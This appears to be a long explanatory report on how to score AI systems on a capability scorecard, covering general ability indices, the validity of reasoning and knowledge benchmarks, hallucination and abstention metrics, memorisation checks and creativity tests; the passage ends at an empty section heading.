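Epoch AI offers two explanations for why AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. On a task that no developer had worked on, however, a general score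 would be a good guide to performance only in the deep world.

"Claudiness" is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. A better test would be to check whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual task. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

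The number of factors also depends on which models and tests are analyzed. Ilić and Gignac (2024), cited by Krakauer, examined 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in a different sample.

Including human scores makes a single scale much harder to defend. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do no better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models struggle with the puzzles and do well on the science questions. No single ranking by ability can fit both results. In 2026, researchers extended the ECI to four abilities and included human groups, from average adults to committees of experts. The four abilities were fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities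 (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering (mainly older benchmarks). Leading models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but behind the experts in fluid intelligence.

The four-ability version predicted missing scores better than a single scale did. However, only 6% of its table contained data, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on earlier ones. These assumptions are plausible, but someone with other data or assumptions might well have found three abilities or five. A scorecard that compares systems with people should still report more than one ability, because the human results rule out a single scale even if they don't show how many abilities to score.

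### Whether equal gaps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It argues mainly that the size of the gaps between scores comes from the logistic curve, a convention rather than a discovery about AI.

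The choice of curve can change which of two gains counts as larger. Suppose one model raises the best score on a benchmark from 50% to 88%, and another later raises it from 95% to 99.5%. On the logistic curve with a = 1, the first gain is worth 1.99 units and the second 2.35, so the later gain is larger. On the cumulative normal curve, another S-shaped curve common in item response theory, the gains are worth 1.18 and 0.93 units, so the earlier gain is larger. Both curves put the models in the same order.

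According to the essay, the choice of curve doesn't change the overall picture much, since ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. It describes changes in the benchmarks as a bigger problem. Benchmark builders design tests to separate the models of their day, and from 2024 on they produced many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. By the essay's estimate, these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If new benchmarks favour what new models are good at, the index will rise faster even if general ability doesn't improve any faster.

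This bears on Epoch AI's prominent claim that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI points to a similar acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons that October. The essay replies that METR's test also combines short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, so the two measures may share the same distortion, but it calls its own evidence far from conclusive. The acceleration may well be real, since the first reasoning models came out at about that time, but the 90% figure depends heavily on how the scale works.

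Time horizons and the ECI also differ on the size of each advance. The essay gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a greater advance than all previous progress in AI. On the ECI, it is a gain of five points, from 150 to 155. Opus 4.6 scores higher on both measures, and a scorecard can safely report that. Neither scale supports saying that one system is "20% more capable" than another.

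### Choosing one score, several or none

A single ability score is good enough for sorting systems into broad groups. Models ten points apart on the ECI will usually rank in the same order on a new benchmark of a familiar kind, if the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for them. The score can also track progress over several years, as long as nobody reads too much into small changes of pace.

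A single overall score is much less reliable for judging how well a model will do a particular job. Epoch AI found that the rank correlation between the ECI and individual benchmarks had a median of 0.90 but went as low as 0.46, even though those benchmarks are part of the index. Specialised models can also be expected to score lower, however good they are in their own field.

The latest models show why a buyer may need separate scores. Lee reports versions of the ECI that use only maths or only software engineering benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads the general index and has a record 170 in maths, but it scores 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The three-point gap may be too small to matter, but the "Claudiness" component, which came from much older models, showed the same division, with OpenAI stronger in maths and Anthropic stronger in software.

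A system can also rank high on the ECI without being good enough for real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

It is sensible to start with one ability score for the reasoning and knowledge columns of a scorecard. A builder should split it if the systems rank clearly differently on reasoning tests than on knowledge tests, or if the intended use depends on one of the two abilities. The systems compared should be about the same age, for the reasons above. With only three or four candidates, the data can't show how many abilities there are, so it is better to list the benchmark results without an ability score. The next section uses a validity study of 56 benchmarks to discuss whether a test measures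 reasoning at all.

This evidence doesn't justify adding creativity or efficiency to the general score. Epoch AI's index leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings, which people often use to compare writing, because it needs scores between 0 and 1. Its formula also has no term for cost or speed.

A general ability score can't support any claim about safety either, because it doesn't measure whether a system refuses dangerous requests or stays within its instructions. Some abilities add to the risk. A high score on the separate cyber version of the ECI means a model is good at cyber tasks, which may be a reason to demand stronger safeguards. Safety tests need their own analysis, and one such analysis has found three factors among them.

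## Scoring reasoning and knowledge

The company's card has separate columns for reasoning and knowledge. As closely as tests allow, the reasoning column measures whether a system can reach an answer it hasn't already stored, and the knowledge column measures whether it can recall facts and recognise when it can't. But many exam questions need both abilities, and tests of the two rank AI models in much the same order.

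### One exam question that needs both

A test question might ask how much iodine-131 is left after 24 days in a sample that starts with 80 grams. Answering it requires knowing that iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, then reasoning that 24 days is three half-lives and that halving 80 three times gives 10 grams. A model that answers "20 grams" may have remembered the wrong half-life or stopped halving too early. A model may also answer correctly without doing either step if its training data contained the question and its answer.

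Two models with opposite weaknesses can get the same score on a test that requires both knowledge and reasoning. Suppose each question requires a model to recall a half-life and use it in a calculation. Model A recalls 90% of the half-lives and does 80% of the calculations correctly, while model B recalls 80% and calculates 90% correctly. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, both models score 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A tester can tell them apart by asking for the half-life on its own, then asking the original question with the half-life supplied. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) similarly recommends that if a benchmark requires facts it isn't meant to measure, testers should test those facts directly and adjust the score.

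Another approach is to sort the questions by whether they test reasoning or knowledge. Scale AI describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, as a test of depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge. Its creators later split HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version, into 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and Artificial Analysis reports a score for each half. Separate scores are useful only if some systems do relatively better on one half than on the other.

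### The study of 56 benchmarks

In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske described two ways to check construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is named after. Tests of the same quality should give similar rankings (convergent validity), and tests of different qualities should agree less (discriminant validity). If a reasoning test agrees with knowledge tests as closely as with other reasoning tests, it may well measure something real, but there is no evidence that it measures reasoning in particular.

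In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, using 53 models that ranged from small open ones with half a billion parameters to commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers would normally compare a new test with an already validated one. Hardly any AI benchmark has been validated, so the team compared groups of benchmarks instead.

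They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's creators claimed it measured. If Stanford's HELM project had already categorized a benchmark, they used its category. The reasoning group included school mathematics, logic puzzles from law school admission tests and common-sense completions of everyday scenes. The knowledge group included MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and questions from medical licensing exams. These labels are rough. For example, the medical questions count as knowledge, although their creators say the exams also test clinical decision-making.

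The researchers then asked two questions:

1. Do benchmarks with the same label rank the models in a similar order?
2. Do benchmarks with different labels agree less than benchmarks with the same label?

The researchers first dropped eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the best model from the median. The other four seemed to rank models by how well they followed the answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two words, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

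Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed with one another fairly consistently, while safety benchmarks agreed much less. Summarisation stood apart from the other capability labels. Among the rest, the average correlation between capability benchmarks with the same label was no higher than between those with different labels (the difference was zero to two decimal places).

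They also used item response theory to analyze the individual answers on 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they estimated either one ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark, then predicted answers they had held back. They scored the predictions from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (perfect). If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict the answers noticeably better than a single ability does.

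| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differed from a knowledge benchmark. The last row compares tests of whether models decline harmful requests with tests of whether they wrongly decline harmless ones, and shows that the method can detect a clear difference.

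The result held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, but it doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Both halves of the sample mixed small and large models, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the general factor, which could hide smaller differences between the labels.

Their test conditions may also have understated some models' reasoning ability. They limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (words or parts of words), so a model that normally writes out its steps had no room for them. Many of the reasoning benchmarks, including the law school puzzles, were multiple-choice. With more room, some models might have gained more on reasoning than on knowledge.

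### Answer formats and a bias test that tracks reasoning

Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate because the benchmarks have a similar design. The same study estimated how much the correlation between benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal depended on a shared label and how much on a shared answer format. When it distinguished three formats (multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that a model judge grades), the effect of a shared format was 0.275 and that of a shared label was 0.138. When it distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a model judge, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and that of the label disappeared.

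These figures probably overstate the importance of format. In these three groups, model judges graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so two benchmarks with the same format were almost always either both refusal tests or both not. Part of the result may come from reasoning and comprehension tests ranking models alike. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, supports the researchers' interpretation, since its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests.

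Cleaner evidence comes from bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark agreed more than two tests of gender bias did, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. The reverse should be true if gender bias and racial bias are distinct qualities. A builder who wants to show that a system reasons better than it recalls should therefore use the same answer format for both tests.

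A single benchmark can also be mislabeled. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, and companies often report a model's accuracy on it as a measure of bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

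BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5, and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. A scorecard that lists BBQ accuracy under safety may be counting reasoning twice.

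### Definitions and statistics in 445 benchmarks

Part of the problem is that benchmark creators often don't say precisely what they want to measure. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read the papers for 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Of the papers, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

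Only 16.0% of the papers in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was more than noise. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence for construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out newer benchmarks and most of those that companies publish without peer review.

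A clearly defined benchmark can still support only a narrow claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a 2021 set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics, but they object to treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. Averaging GSM8K into a scorecard column called "reasoning" therefore implies a broader claim than its scores support.

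### Right answers and wrong guesses

An ordinary knowledge percentage counts right answers and treats "I don't know" as a mistake, so a system can only gain by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that also counts wrong guesses. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident.

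A grading model puts each answer into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. The benchmark has three measures:

- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ all questions that the model didn't answer correctly
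- net score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions

The separate parts matter because two systems could both get 60 of 100 questions right, even though one usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer and the other usually abstains.

| | Guesser | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 36 | 8 |
| Not attempted | 4 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% | 8 ÷ 40 = 20% |
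| Net score | 24 | 52 |

A scorecard that shows only "Knowledge 60%" makes the two models look identical, although the guesser gives its users more than four times as many false answers. Real models have differed in the same way. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy at 39%, but Jackson and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. That is about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5.

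The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as the share of all answers that are wrong, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Both figures can't be shares of all answers, since they add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

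The rate can also be high for a system that rarely makes mistakes. If a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets nine wrong and abstains once, its hallucination rate is 90%, the same as the guesser's. A scorecard should therefore also show the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

None of the three measures is enough alone. A system that never answers has a hallucination rate of 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The net score has a similar weakness, because a system that always abstains gets zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at the launch in 2025. The best net score then was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus.

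By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, although changes to the questions may explain some of the rise. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but its net score was 43 because it answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly.

The net score also gives the harm of a wrong answer the same weight as the benefit of a right one, so a system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when its confidence is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). A law firm might decide that a false citation does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, which raises the threshold to 80%. With that weighting, the guesser would score 60 − 4 × 36 = −84 and the abstainer 60 − 4 × 8 = 28.

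Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination separately in its Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate. The guesser would gain 6.5 index points from this benchmark, and the abstainer would gain 10. This rewards caution, but readers can't tell from the total whether a system gained its points by knowing more or by guessing less.

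Models' tendency to guess may justify a separate knowledge column better than recall does. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the general index but badly on the net score because they often guessed. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and generally weaker model, did comparatively well on the net score. The study of 56 benchmarks couldn't have found this difference, because it scored its knowledge benchmarks by correct answers and counted refusals as wrong.

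AA-Omniscience is run without tools, so like any such test, it is less informative about a system that can look things up. Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still helps such a system, for example by letting it recognise an acronym before it searches. That is plausible, but a buyer whose system will search company documents should test it with those documents.

### Memorised items and altered tests

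A model can pass a reasoning item by recall if it saw the item and its answer in training. Memorising part of the solution or a closely related problem may be enough. When a quality has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues advise benchmark creators to say what doesn't count as that quality. Their example is that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning.

An altered-item test checks for this by changing the items so that a stored answer no longer helps. The iodine question could start with 96 grams and run for 32 days, which makes the answer 6 grams. A model that still answers "10 grams" is repeating a stored answer. Testers can also write new questions of a similar kind, or use a program to generate new ones for each test. Rewording a question without changing its answer is a weaker check, because a model may still recognise the question.

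A drop in the score gives a rough estimate of how much the model has memorised. Suppose that a model scores 90% on the original items and 75% on altered ones. If it always passes the items it has memorised and passes 75% of the rest, then

0.90 = memorised share + (1 − memorised share) × 0.75

and the memorised share is 60%. A drop of 15 points can thus mean that the model had stored the answers to most of the test.

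This calculation is valid only if the altered items are as hard as the originals, and they may not be. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Replacing them with larger numbers could lower a model's score even if it had never seen the originals. A good control is a model that finished training before the original items came out. If its score drops as much as the tested model's, the new items are probably just harder.

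Published evidence that memorisation raises benchmark scores is mixed. In 2025, Bean and colleagues noted that scores fell significantly on a new set of questions similar to GSM8K's, and concluded that memorisation had probably raised scores on the original. The models in that comparison are now outdated, so the size of the drop shouldn't be applied to current ones. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, also found signs of memorisation, but GPT-5.2 Pro's results on FrontierMath gave no sign of it. Evaluators therefore need to test for memorisation on each benchmark rather than assume its effect.

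Benchmark maintainers try to prevent models from copying answers. For the current version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed 600 questions that it had published with the original set. It runs AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks, on 657 private tasks. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, it gives zero to any attempt in which the agent looked up the solution. Private items protect against copying, but outsiders have more difficulty finding faulty ones. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses unfamiliar games, where stored facts should help less.

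Memorisation could also explain some of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge tests. The reasoning benchmarks in the study of 56 date from 2022 or earlier, so the models may have seen many of the questions in training. If a model recalls the answers, a reasoning test measures its knowledge instead. Running both kinds of test with new questions and enough room to work out an answer would show whether reasoning and knowledge scores diverge.

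### Two labels, one label or narrower tasks

If a scorecard has separate columns for reasoning and knowledge, its tests should separate the two abilities. Reasoning questions should be new and supply the necessary facts. Knowledge questions should require facts but no calculation, and their scoring should distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. If the systems still rank the same on both tests, the second column does little except give that ranking more weight in the total.

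The extra weight from scoring reasoning and knowledge separately can change which system ranks first. Suppose system A scores 95 on reasoning and knowledge and 80 on creativity, efficiency and safety, while system B scores 85 on all five. With five equally weighted columns, A leads by 86 to 85. If reasoning and knowledge share one of four equally weighted columns, A's mean falls to 83.75 and B leads.

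Merging reasoning and knowledge into one score is the better default for a general comparison based on ordinary accuracy benchmarks. A name such as "accuracy on academic questions" is less misleading than "intelligence". The number of wrong answers per 100 questions should stay outside the merged score, because high accuracy would otherwise make up for frequent guessing.

When the builder of a scorecard knows what the system is for, scores on specific tasks are more useful than broad scores for "reasoning" and "knowledge". Jackson and colleagues tested models in six fields and found that the leaders came from three different companies, so the best model for legal facts may not be the best for medical ones. For a tax adviser, the scorecard could replace "Reasoning 92%" with "solved 46 of 50 new tax calculations with the rules supplied". It could replace "Knowledge 95%" with "answered 150 of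 200 questions on tax law correctly, got 10 wrong and declined 40". These results wouldn't show how the system handles contract law, but the adviser could use them to decide which answers need checking.

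## Scoring creativity

The company's card gives its system 87% for creativity. A percentage for reasoning or knowledge can be a share of correct answers, but most creativity tests have no correct answers. They also measure such different things that a good result on one often doesn't predict a good one on another.

### Why "87% creative" has no denominator

Psychologists usually call something creative if it is both new and appropriate to its purpose. By this definition, neither a random string of words nor a speech copied from a website would count as a creative wedding speech.

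Neither part of this definition, novelty or appropriateness, has a natural maximum. An answer can only be new compared with something else, and *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that different tests compare answers with existing texts, known solutions or common associations. Whether an answer is appropriate depends on what it is for. Nobody can list every creative wedding speech, so a creativity score of 87% can't be the share of them that a system has produced and must come from a scale that someone chose.

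### Five kinds of test

Word-distance tests measure how far apart in meaning a system's words are. The best known, the Divergent Association Task (DAT), asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, such as "ocean", "mathematics", "hammer" and "justice". Software turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the distance between every two words:

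distance = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The score is the average distance between pairs of words, usually among the first seven valid ones, where distance is one minus similarity, multiplied by 100. An average similarity of 0.13 therefore gives a score of 87. Similarity can be negative, so the scale runs to 200 and the score isn't a percentage.

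A high DAT score doesn't require creativity. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) reported averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models, but a simple program that chose words by their distances got 94.1. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that random nouns scored at least as high as every family of models they tested. Since the DAT ignores appropriateness, they proposed a version in which each word must also relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "harmony", "fragmentation" and "coalition", among others. Smaller models often did best on this version, while more advanced ones chose words that were more fitting but less varied.

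In unusual-uses tasks, the test-taker lists new uses for an everyday object. For a bottle, "vase" is an obvious answer and "rolling pin" a less obvious one. People or a model then grade the list. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), a model grades the creativity and coherence of five uses. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) notes that models sometimes match or exceed the average human score. This may not mean much, because Schapiro and colleagues point to evidence that material from this task has leaked into training data.

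Experts can also grade whole works. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) introduced the Torrance Test for Creative Writing, a set of 14 tests that a short story passes or fails. One covers the ending, another the perspective and voice. A typical task is a story of at least 2,000 words, in the style of the New Yorker, about a woman's disorienting night in a maternity ward. Ten experts assessed 48 stories, and stories by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass a test than stories by expert writers. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) reached a different conclusion about models, using stories of about 450 words and judges who weren't all experts. Both studies tested models that are now outdated, but their disagreement suggests that a scorecard should state the length of the works and who graded them.

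Overlap tests measure how much of a text already exists elsewhere. For the Creativity Index, one of the tests in *CreativityPrism*, a model continues a passage from a novel, and software looks for the same word sequences in a large collection of existing text. Fewer matches mean a higher score, so gibberish would score high, as would a copied plot retold in new words.

Finally, creativity can be scored by user votes, as in Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking. Users enter a prompt, such as a request for a poem, and pick the better of two answers. Their votes are used to calculate an Elo rating for each model. Schapiro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between these ratings and scores on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. A creativity column based on the votes would therefore largely repeat the scorecard's reasoning and knowledge columns.

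### One good answer or many different ones

Each voter compares only one answer from each system, so a system can win most votes while giving nearly everyone the same idea. Suppose 100 bakers ask two systems for a shop name. System A suggests "The Golden Crust" to all of them, and system B suggests 100 different names. If 70 bakers prefer A's suggestion and use it, 70 bakeries will have the same name, but A will still win 70% of the votes.

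A model can score well on a creativity test and still give repetitive answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) in the study by Schapiro and colleagues, but it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. None of the tests they examined significantly predicted how much a model varied its answers to open-ended prompts. Training may be partly responsible for the repetition. After five models were trained to follow instructions, their average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words a model used across 40 answers fell from 296 to 97.

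Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured variety directly in *NoveltyBench*. They gave 20 models 1,100 prompts that different people would probably answer differently, and sampled ten answers to each. A classifier then grouped answers together if a user who had seen one would gain nothing from another. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The classifier agreed with human labels only 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, and 71% according to its appendix.

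The benchmark also has a "utility" score that combines variety with quality. A reward model trained to predict human preferences grades each answer from 1 to 10. An answer that repeats an earlier one scores zero, and later answers count for less because the user may have stopped asking. Ten identical answers graded 8 have a utility of about 1.8, while ten different answers graded 6 have a utility of 6.

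| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

These models are old, but the last two rows show why a scorecard needs both measures. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the most varied answers, but so many were poor that its utility was lower than GPT-4o's.

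Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts. They named eight different cars when asked for the best car to get in 2023. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper. This repetition may not be a fault, since a buyer might want consistent advice. Zhang and colleagues don't settle which prompts call for variety, and they note that consistency is crucial in fields such as healthcare and law.

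### Whether different systems have the same ideas

Using several systems doesn't guarantee variety, because their answers may be similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and had more than 70 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 in the main analysis. Answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

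*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original study set its baseline too low. The baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, which any two answers to the same request will exceed. The 2026 paper instead compared answers to the same request that contained different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all pairs were above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety, so an effect remains but is much smaller than it first appeared.

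The critique also corrects the example about time, but the models still don't look much more original. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% compared time to a river. Of the answers Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% made that comparison and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

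They rightly ask how varied human answers would be, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. They tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by ten models with human-written stories from a Reddit forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, according to both people and automatic methods. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) cites a similar finding by Wenger and Kenett for standard creativity tasks. The evidence that models vary less than people is therefore fairly good, even though the original study didn't establish it.

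Different companies' models may be giving increasingly similar answers. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses task, the average distance (1 − cosine similarity) between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They collected one answer per model and prompt, and have not yet checked whether the answers have only become more alike in length or layout.

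Users can get more variety by asking for it, but only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues found that three models roughly matched the human group when asked repeatedly for a different answer in the same conversation. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the prompt instead, for example by asking for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. In *IDEAFix* (2026), better prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but the models' ideas remained alike as a group. Asking again helps a user who wants several ideas, but it doesn't add variety across many users who each ask once.

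### How far the measures agree

*CreativityPrism* combines eight tasks and 17 metrics into separate scores for quality, novelty and diversity. When Hou and colleagues tested 17 models, metrics of quality mostly correlated with one another, as did metrics of diversity, but metrics of novelty did not. One novelty metric measures surprising turns between neighbouring sentences in a story, and another measures whether a program solves a problem differently from known solutions. The correlation between these two was −0.25, which is imprecise with only 17 models but gives no reason to treat them as measures of the same trait.

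Hou and colleagues consider the low correlations a strength of their framework, because they show that no single metric can represent novelty. This is a good reason to use several metrics, but not to average them. Some might measure something other than creativity, and an average would hide that.

Low agreement also means that a single creativity score depends heavily on the builder's choice of tests and weights. Two models from the study illustrate this:

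| | Quality | Novelty | Diversity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.405 | 0.340 | 0.640 | 0.462 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.352 | 0.440 | 0.553 | 0.448 |

OLMo2-7B leads when the three scores are weighted equally, but Mistral-24B leads by 0.446 to 0.431 when novelty counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. Hou and colleagues publish an overall score for convenience, but they advise readers to use only the results for the dimension and type of task that interest them.

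### Model judges and human readers

Most large creativity benchmarks use model judges because human raters are slow and expensive. To check the judges in *CreativityPrism*, Hou and colleagues first measured how far people agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.66 for the metrics they kept. They then left out one person at a time and tested whether the model agreed with the remaining people about as well as that person had, and all the judges they kept passed.

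A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when people agree only moderately with each other, a model can match them without being very accurate. The researchers also dropped metrics that failed the checks, and their samples were small. For most tasks the human graders were computer scientists rather than experts in creative work.

The story tests are an exception, because expert verdicts already existed. In 2023, *Art or Artifice?* found that models couldn't reproduce those verdicts. Two years later, the open model Qwen2.5-72B passed the check on the five tests, out of 14, that *CreativityPrism* uses. This doesn't show that a model can replace the experts on the other nine.

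Model judges do worse when answers are close in quality. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with those from models. The correlation was substantially lower for answers that people considered about equally good, and for answers that people disagreed about. Part of the first drop is statistical, since any judge's correlation falls when the answers differ less in quality. Still, a scorecard that compares leading systems will include many close cases. A model judge is probably good enough to filter out answers that ignore the request, but people should choose between the best ones.

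### Whether human tests suit machines

One objection to many of these procedures is that psychologists designed them for people. A person who names ten unrelated words must search their memory, while a model may have memorised a list of suitable words. The tests aren't especially good measures of people's creativity either. According to Schapiro and colleagues, DAT scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the unusual-uses task, which correlate at only about 0.2 with people's reports of their own creative achievements.

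The results for models partly support the objection. On the Remote Associates Test, a system must find the word that connects three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Scores on this test predicted writing ability, but not after Schapiro and colleagues controlled for general ability. But the DAT's correlations with three writing benchmarks ranged from 0.49 to 0.76 and remained significant after the same correction, although two of those benchmarks use models as judges.

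A scorecard builder could reply that it doesn't matter whether a machine is creative in the human sense, as long as its outputs are useful. That answers the objection well, but it also removes the main reason to use a human test. If only the outputs matter, it is better to grade real ones, such as shop names, than to infer their quality from a list of unrelated nouns. The builder must also decide who the outputs should be useful to, because a service with thousands of customers needs many good names, while one baker needs only one.

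### A defensible minimum

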